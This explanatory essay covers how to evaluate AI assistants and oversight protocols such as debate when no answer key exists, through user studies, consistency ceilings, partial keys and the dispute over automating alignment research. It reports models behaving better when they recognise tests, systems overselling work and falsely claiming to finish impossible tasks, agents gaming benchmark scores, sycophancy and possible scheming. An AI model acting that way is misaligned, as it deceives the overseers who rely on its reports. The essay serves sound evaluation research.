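In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge a finished piece of work. They trained a small Llama model to account for how its response would affect the rest of a conversation, which encouraged it to ask useful questions early. They then recruited 201 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with an AI assistant. They assigned the type of document, and participants picked a topic from a list. Each person worked with the trained model, the original model, or the original model instructed to ask questions.

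Participants rated the conversation every three turns and the document at the end. Compared with the original model, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. Participants rated 57% of its documents as very good, and 39% of the original model's. Instructing the model to ask questions was less effective, partly because it then asked unnecessary ones.

These participants were better placed than a hired annotator to judge the documents, because they had helped write them and knew what they wanted to say. But the study didn't require anyone to publish the blog post or apply for anything with the personal statement. The ratings show that people liked their documents when they finished them, and a document can fail later for reasons its author didn't notice.

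### How consistent people are

Even a person's own choices make an imperfect answer key, because people don't always choose the same way twice. Suppose the director sees the same pairs of summaries again a few weeks later and repeats 80% of her choices. Assume that she has a stable preference within each pair, and that each choice independently matches it with probability q. She repeats a choice if both choices match her preference or if neither does, so

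q² + (1 − q)² = 0.8

This gives q ≈ 0.89. A system that knew her preferences perfectly would score only about 89%, because the other 11% of the key consists of her own slips. (The equation has a second solution, q ≈ 0.11, in which she usually chooses the option she likes less. Her consistency can't rule this out, so the experimenter has to assume that she mostly chooses what she prefers.)

A less knowledgeable system also loses marks. If it is right about her preference a share k of the time, its expected score is

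kq + (1 − k)(1 − q)

When k is 0.8, the score is about 73%.

An 80% repeat rate is realistic for some kinds of question. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave 1,052 American adults the same social survey twice, two weeks apart, and people repeated 79.5% of their answers. The researchers also used two-hour interviews and other survey answers to build an AI simulation of each person. These simulations predicted 72.8% of the original answers, and a model with extra training on other participants' answers predicted 75.2%. Always guessing the most common answer would have predicted 59.3%.

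Under the assumptions above, the ceiling is again about 89%, so the simulations fall roughly 14 to 16 points short of it. They are only 4 to 7 points below the 79.5% repeat rate, but that rate is lower than the ceiling because it compares two answers that can both contain slips, while a system's predictions needn't contain any. Many of the survey questions had more than two options, but this hardly changes the ceiling if people's slips are spread evenly over the other options.

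The assumptions matter more:

- **Some choices may be less consistent than others.** If the director always repeats half of her choices and repeats the rest 60% of the time, her repeat rate is still 80%, but the ceiling falls to about 86%.
- **She may remember her earlier answers.** If she repeats them to seem consistent, the calculation makes the ceiling too high.
- **Her preferences may change between the two tests.** The calculation would then treat a real change as a slip and make the ceiling too low.
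- **She may make the same mistake twice.** If she overlooks a wrong figure both times, she is perfectly consistent, and the key is still wrong about what she would want if she noticed it.

For close choices, there may be no stable preference at all, as theories of constructed preference suggest, and then q has nothing to measure.

If the experimenter asked the director three times and recorded her most common choice, random slips would matter less and the ceiling would rise from 89% to about 96%. A system could also beat the 89% ceiling by predicting her slips, for example by learning that she picks the shorter summary when she is tired. This would improve its predictions of her choices without making it any better at giving her what she wants.

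### Asking again after the outcome

The director approves a summary based on her beliefs about the report, and the system may have influenced those beliefs. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) argue that training on immediate ratings therefore rewards a system for making people too optimistic. They propose asking for the rating after the person has seen the outcome, or a simulation of it.

The researchers tested this with 200 people in an imaginary shop. Participants saw a list of products with the features hidden and received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They could ask a chatbot about the feature and the price, then decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice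 to measure regret.

Some participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the others used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Another language model supplied both sets of ratings.

| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Rating after the outcome | Utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

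Utility is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

If the experiment had stopped at the immediate ratings, the two chatbots would have looked equally good. The second rating can still miss false claims, though, because people who bought nothing got no new information. If a chatbot wrongly persuaded someone that no television had 8K resolution, they didn't buy one and had no reason to lower their rating.

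In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight participants installed a browser extension that asked them to rate an ordinary conversation with a chatbot and asked again when a related email arrived, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, the extension recorded 182 conversations and collected both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart.

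Participants changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 cases, lowering it in 32. Trust was the only one of five qualities to change significantly (p = 0.045), but this is weak evidence because it comes from eight people and five tests. More than two-thirds of the recorded conversations were about homework. A related email doesn't prove that anyone had acted on the chatbot's advice.

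The interviews are more informative about why people change their minds. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another became more critical of the chatbot's flattering answers because the study kept asking about them. So a person's second rating can fall even if the answer led to no bad outcome. Researchers could check for this by also asking some people to rate again at random times, when nothing relevant had happened.

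### Approval, endorsement and use

Suppose the director approves a one-page summary on Tuesday and takes it to the board on Thursday. Several members attack the report's methods, and on Friday she wishes the summary had kept the methods section. The summary succeeds if we measure whether she approved it at first or whether she used it, but fails if we measure whether she still endorsed it afterward.

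Immediate approval is the easiest judgement to collect, but it favours whatever makes a good impression. In *CollabBench* (2026), 15 people worked with different versions of an assistant on household tasks. Training that rewarded warmth made little difference to how many steps the tasks took, but people rated the warmer assistant as much more helpful and trustworthy. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that AI systems designed to seek a relationship with the user improved people's mood in the moment, but the benefit shrank over repeated sessions and long-term wellbeing did not improve. People may reasonably value a pleasant conversation, but their approval doesn't show that the assistant helped with anything else.

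Asking for endorsement later lets the person take account of consequences, including those they didn't foresee, but it also gives the assistant credit or blame for luck. If the board attacked the methods because of a scandal that broke on Wednesday, a bad verdict from the director on Friday would be unfair to an assistant that did exactly what she asked on Tuesday. An experimenter could ask her on Friday whether the summary was what she had meant by her request and, separately, whether she would now want a different one. Her first answer is about her intention, and her second is closer to her considered preference. She may misremember what she meant, though, or her aims may have changed since Tuesday.

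Actual use shows what people do rather than what they say. *MindCopilot* (2026) recorded how 30 people used several versions of a writing assistant. Between the first and last versions that offered suggestions, the share people accepted rose from 19% to 28%, but editing time fell only from about 33 minutes to 31. People may accept a suggestion because it is good, or because it is available and good enough. They also act on bad advice, as the participant who emailed colleagues about the repealed policy did. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI system's advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. The quality of advice matters more if people follow it, but their following it isn't evidence that it was good.

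### A judge who knows less than the system

In debate experiments, the judge has less information or skill than the system. No study in the table pairs such a judge with an answer key based on what the participant wants.

| Study | Whose wants set the standard? | Did the researchers make the judge know less? | When did people give their verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (GATE) | The participant's | No | Soon after the interview |
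| Kirk and colleagues (PRISM) | The participant's | No | Immediately |
| Wu and colleagues (CollabLLM) | The participant's, for an assigned type of document | No | During and just after the task |
| Liang and colleagues (RLHS) | The researchers' | Yes, by hiding product features | Before and after learning the outcome |
| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | The participant's | No | Immediately and about two days later |

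The imaginary shop study comes closest to testing against the requester's own judgement. The chatbot could see the products' features but the buyer couldn't, and the experimenter later revealed them. But the researchers assigned the requirement, so it was a planted intention rather than the buyer's own, and no buyer received a real product. The study also compared two ways of training a chatbot, and didn't test whether a second chatbot arguing against the first would have helped buyers choose.

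Unlike in the shop case, the participant in the repealed workplace policy case had a real need for the information, couldn't tell that the chatbot was wrong, and found out later. But nobody designed it as a test, and the participant might still trust the answer if the colleague hadn't spoken up.

Researchers have good reason to be careful about creating such situations deliberately, because they would have to let people act on advice that might be wrong. Liang and colleagues used simulated outcomes in training to avoid the practical and ethical problems of exposing people to real consequences. Small purchases would be a reasonable start. People who already planned to buy headphones could write down what they wanted, then choose a pair after a consultancy or a debate between systems that had read the full specifications and test reports. A month later, the researchers could check whether the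 headphones had the features each person listed and ask whether they would buy them again. Someone might report that the headphones hurt after an hour, though they hadn't listed comfort.

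## Does success on checkable tasks carry over to tasks without an answer key?

For many of the tasks that oversight protocols are meant for, nobody finds out the right answer, or they find out too late. Researchers therefore test a protocol on questions whose answers they know and infer that it will also work on questions whose answers they don't. For example, if debate makes judges more accurate on questions about a story they can't read, researchers hope it will also help judges decide whether a new AI system is scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own).

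### What has to stay the same

Success on questions with answer keys carries over to questions without them only if judges make similar mistakes on both. Questions with answer keys give a biased sample of those mistakes, because experimenters prefer questions on which careful people agree. For example, a judge who gets a question about a story wrong is probably missing a relevant passage. A judge of a safety question may have all the relevant information but weigh it badly, and a protocol that supplies missing passages might not fix that.

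Irving and Askell leave open whether people who judge debates well in one subject also judge them well in others, but they think the ability to evaluate arguments might carry over even where expertise doesn't. They also suspect that debate corrects the mistakes of judges above some threshold of ability and amplifies the mistakes of those below it. If the threshold varies between questions, which they consider possible, the same judge could be good enough for questions about stories but too weak for safety assessments.

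The AI systems also need to have similar incentives and skill in both settings. Irving and Askell warn that honesty might win in an experiment only because the liars lacked practice. Systems trained for a long time on verdicts that nobody can check would get that practice. A system may also behave better when it recognises a test. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says that Anthropic found a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. Removing it made the model both less aware and less misaligned. His best guess is that this awareness explains only a small part of the recent improvement in Anthropic's models.

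Finally, the judge needs something to check. In a debate about a story, this is a verified quotation, and in a debate about code, it may be an input that makes the program fail. It is less clear what a judge could check when the question is how much an experiment reveals about a system's future behaviour.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives related conditions for training a system on an easier task instead of the real one. In its example, a model learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will become good at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. For this to work, success at predicting results must indicate success at designing experiments, and both that link and the model's skill must carry over from training to real use. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, a model can predict their results very well and still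 design bad experiments.

Some evidence suggests that results carry over from one judge to another. In his 2024 talk, Leike described an experiment on school mathematics in which one model tried to convince a small verifier model of correct solutions and another tried to convince it of wrong ones. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution also became faster and more accurate at telling right from wrong. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. Leike was surprised that training against a small model helped people. The experiment supports using a small model in place of human judges during training, but the problems were easy and had known answers, so it doesn't show what happens without an answer key.

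### The dispute over automated alignment research

In 2026, researchers debated this inference mainly in connection with alignment research, because a leading plan for making very capable AI systems safe is to have AI systems do much of that research. Some of the work is easy to check, such as a mathematical proof. Other tasks are "fuzzy", meaning they have no clear criteria for success. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a photograph shows a bus. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* focuses on fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

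In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike is optimistic partly because he sets a modest goal. People only have to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They should be able to read and understand what the system does, because alignment research is their own field. Much of the work already has a measure, such as PGR for weak-to-strong training. Where there is none, Leike suggests writing a rubric, letting the system optimise for it, and refining it until it is hard to exploit. Systems may lack research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, but they could make up for this by trying lots of ideas and repeating the most interesting results many times. He adds that decisions about which ideas to pursue take up very little of his team's time.

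The opposing paper is by four researchers at AISI, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018. They argue that even if AI systems don't sabotage the research, it could still produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment.

Success on checkable tasks may not carry over, partly because training on reviewers' approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose a system's work contains 200 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 185 of the 250, or 74%. If training removes only the kinds of error they caught, the next batch of work contains 20 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones, and the same reviewers catch only about 35%. An experiment on the first batch would therefore give a catch rate about twice as high as the reviewers' rate on the second.

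The other reason is that pieces of evidence can share a flaw. The paper gives a hypothetical example of ten studies that each suggest a new system isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. To use invented numbers, suppose that scheming and not scheming are equally likely at first, and that each favourable result is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. Ten independent results would give odds of 2¹⁰ to 1 against scheming, or about a 0.1% chance of it. If the shared theory means that all ten results always come out the same way, they count as only one result, and the chance is 33%. An assessment that treated them as independent would then understate the chance of scheming by a factor of more than 300, even if every study were sound.

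This weakens Leike's suggestion about repeating results. Repetition reduces random errors, but copies of one model would bring the same assumptions to each attempt. Refining a rubric has a similar limit, because someone has to notice how the system exploited it.

Leike's side can reply that total errors fell from 250 to 65 in the example about reviewers, so errors can become harder to catch while the work gets better. The paper also says only that AI research might contain more errors after review than human research does. Researchers can, in principle, detect shared assumptions, and the paper mentions a technique from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another.

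Human scientists have also shared mistaken assumptions. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory corrected them. The AISI researchers answer that alignment may not allow such a correction, because a company could release a dangerous system based on a wrong assessment. Leike expects AI systems to take over the work gradually, which would give people more chances to notice mistakes, but he also warns that automated research might greatly speed up progress.

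So far, Leike's case is stronger for individual pieces of research than for combining them into a judgement about safety. His best evidence is that Anthropic's models improved on tests of bad behaviour that another model can recognise. However, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports, from its author's experience, that current systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. One person's experience can't show how common this is, but if it is widespread, tests on small, easy tasks will make systems look better than they are.

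The AISI researchers propose two ways to study hard judgements with known answers. Non-experts could attempt tasks that experts find easy to judge, much as in sandwiching. Alternatively, AI systems could work on research problems that people solved after the systems' training data ended.

### A hidden truth and an unsettled want

Both sides of this dispute are mostly arguing about questions that have a true answer whatever overseers would like, such as whether a system is scheming. But how much risk of scheming overseers should accept depends on what people want, and better evidence about the system won't settle it.

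The finance director faces both kinds of question. She may ask whether the new warehouse will pay for itself within ten years, which has a true answer that nobody can check before Thursday's board meeting. She may also ask which sections the summary should keep, and that answer depends on what she wants.

| | Will the warehouse pay for itself? | Which sections should stay? |
|---|---|---|
| Why there is no answer key | Nobody knows yet | The answer differs between people |
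| Who could supply one | An accountant, roughly; anyone, in ten years | The director |
| What happens if a debater misleads her | She is wrong about the warehouse | She is wrong about the report, or she changes what she wants |

Success on checkable questions isn't necessarily evidence of success on questions without an answer key. As with story questions, even a perfect test of an assistant's forecasts wouldn't measure whether it finds out what each user wants. The two proposals from AISI don't solve this problem either, because an expert accountant can assess the forecast without knowing which section the director wants to keep.

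The incentives also differ, because a debater can change what the director wants but not what the warehouse will cost. An experiment on hidden facts could show that honest debaters beat dishonest ones without testing whether debaters learn to change what she wants.

Leike said in his talk that someone who saw only the 2023 weak-to-strong results on language tasks would have expected much better results on preferences. This suggests that success on factual tasks may not carry over to preferences. Both kinds of task had answer keys, so the comparison doesn't test whether success carries over to tasks without one.

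### Partial keys

An experimenter who doesn't know the right answer may still know something about it. In Irving and Askell's résumé test, the experimenter doesn't know whom to call back, but does know that the applicant's name shouldn't matter. (In the study behind the test, which used about 5,000 résumés, employers' replies depended partly on whether the name sounded white or African American.) Irving and Askell call this knowledge a partial source of truth. The experimenter can use it as a partial answer key, to show that some verdicts must be wrong but not to confirm that any one verdict is right.

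Suppose that a judge assesses 1,000 résumés under two names each, and the verdict changes with the name in 200 cases. If each applicant either deserves a call or doesn't, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong in each of those cases. At least 200 of the 2,000 verdicts are therefore wrong. In general, if verdicts differ in a share d of the pairs, then

error rate ≥ d/2

The experimenter can calculate this lower bound of 10% without knowing who should get a call. But the judge could also be wrong both times about the other 800 applicants, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. For example, a judge who rejected everyone would be perfectly consistent but wrong about every applicant who should get a call. The experimenter should also repeat some résumés without changing the name, because a careless judge might change verdicts at random.

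Irving and Askell want to know whether a debate would reduce this kind of bias. If a debater argued against an applicant based on the applicant's name, the judge might find the argument obviously racist. They point out that their experiment would differ in an important way from the original, in which the employers didn't know they were being studied.

The same idea applies to the wording of a request. If "Shorten this report for me" and "Please make this report shorter" come from the same person in the same situation, a judge should prefer the same summary for both. Many reward models failed a similar test in the *RMGAP* experiments. It is hard to find two wordings that mean the same thing, since "tidy up this report" might suggest that the person wants only the repetition removed.

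An experimenter can test whether a judge considers intention by using requests with the same wording but different purposes, so that the better response to one is the worse response to the other. Suppose the director and a researcher with a journal's word limit both give the assistant the same report and say "Shorten this report for me", but each has explained the purpose in an earlier message. The experimenter prepares one summary for each of them. A judge who considers the purpose should prefer the summary prepared for the person asking. A judge who ignores it will choose the same summary both times and be right exactly once, however well written that summary is. A judge therefore can't gain by ignoring what people want, as it could with a fixed answer key.

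It also requires more knowledge than the résumé test does. The experimenter has to know which of the two summaries each person would prefer, though not the best possible summary for either.

| What the experimenter changes | What should happen | What could pass without being right |
|---|---|---|
| The name on a résumé | The verdict stays the same | A judge who rejects everyone |
| The wording of a request but not its meaning | The verdict stays the same | A judge who always picks the shorter summary |
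| The user's purpose but not the request | The preferred summary changes to suit the purpose | A judge who misses a false figure in both summaries |
| One answer, by adding a flaw | The flawed version scores lower | A judge who notices only the kinds of flaw people add |
| A task, by making it impossible | The system reports that it can't finish | A system that also gives up on possible tasks |

Results already exist for the last row. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites a report from OpenAI that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Leike warns that when flaws are added, the choice of flaws matters a lot, and that realistic ones are hard to produce. He suggests training models to add flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible, which would partly address the worry about errors that reviewers miss.

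Partial keys could also help test whether success carries over. Researchers could measure how often irrelevant details change a judge's verdicts, first on questions with known answers and then on questions without them. If the rate rose from 5% to 30%, they would have good reason to distrust the judge on the second set. If it stayed at 5%, that would be only mildly encouraging, because the judge could be consistently wrong on those questions.

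### A key built from behaviour

In August 2026, Anthropic released *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that scored AI systems on bad behaviour instead of correct answers. They had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to train ten kinds of failure out of small models. The failures included deception, complying with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, which they define as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth. They present the study partly as a reply to the AISI paper, since they use a benchmark rather than a fallible person's judgement to determine whether a method works.

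Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on each is the share of the distance to perfect behaviour that training covers:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model behaved well 60% of the time before training and 90% afterwards, training closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if a method fails to improve even one of them. They also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

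Claude's best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. To see whether the gains carried over, the researchers tested each failure on another benchmark, which the agents had never seen. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. Chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and did better in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. This suggests that experimenters who want gains to carry over should start with several different tests of the same thing.

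The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, but the comparison favoured the agents because only they could revise their methods after seeing scores. For most failures, the agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. The agent was optimising the Petri score, so the trial is weaker evidence of transfer than the main experiments, which used Petri only for testing. The agent also had to treat all ten failures together, because fixing one can make another worse. Chen and colleagues cite a study which found that training a model to be consistent can reinforce misaligned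 tendencies it already has, which is a reason to be careful about using partial keys as training targets.

The study is good evidence that improvements on some tests of a known failure can carry over to other tests of the same failure. It doesn't resolve the main concern in the AISI paper, because someone still has to judge what the scores imply about a system in real use. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that there is no benchmark for a failure nobody has identified.

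They define reward hacking as exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing "what the user actually wants", which sounds close to the director's problem. But to score it, a benchmark's designers have to decide in advance what counts as the user's goal. Nearly everyone would object to the ten failures, such as blackmail, so a model could avoid all of them and still get the director's request wrong.
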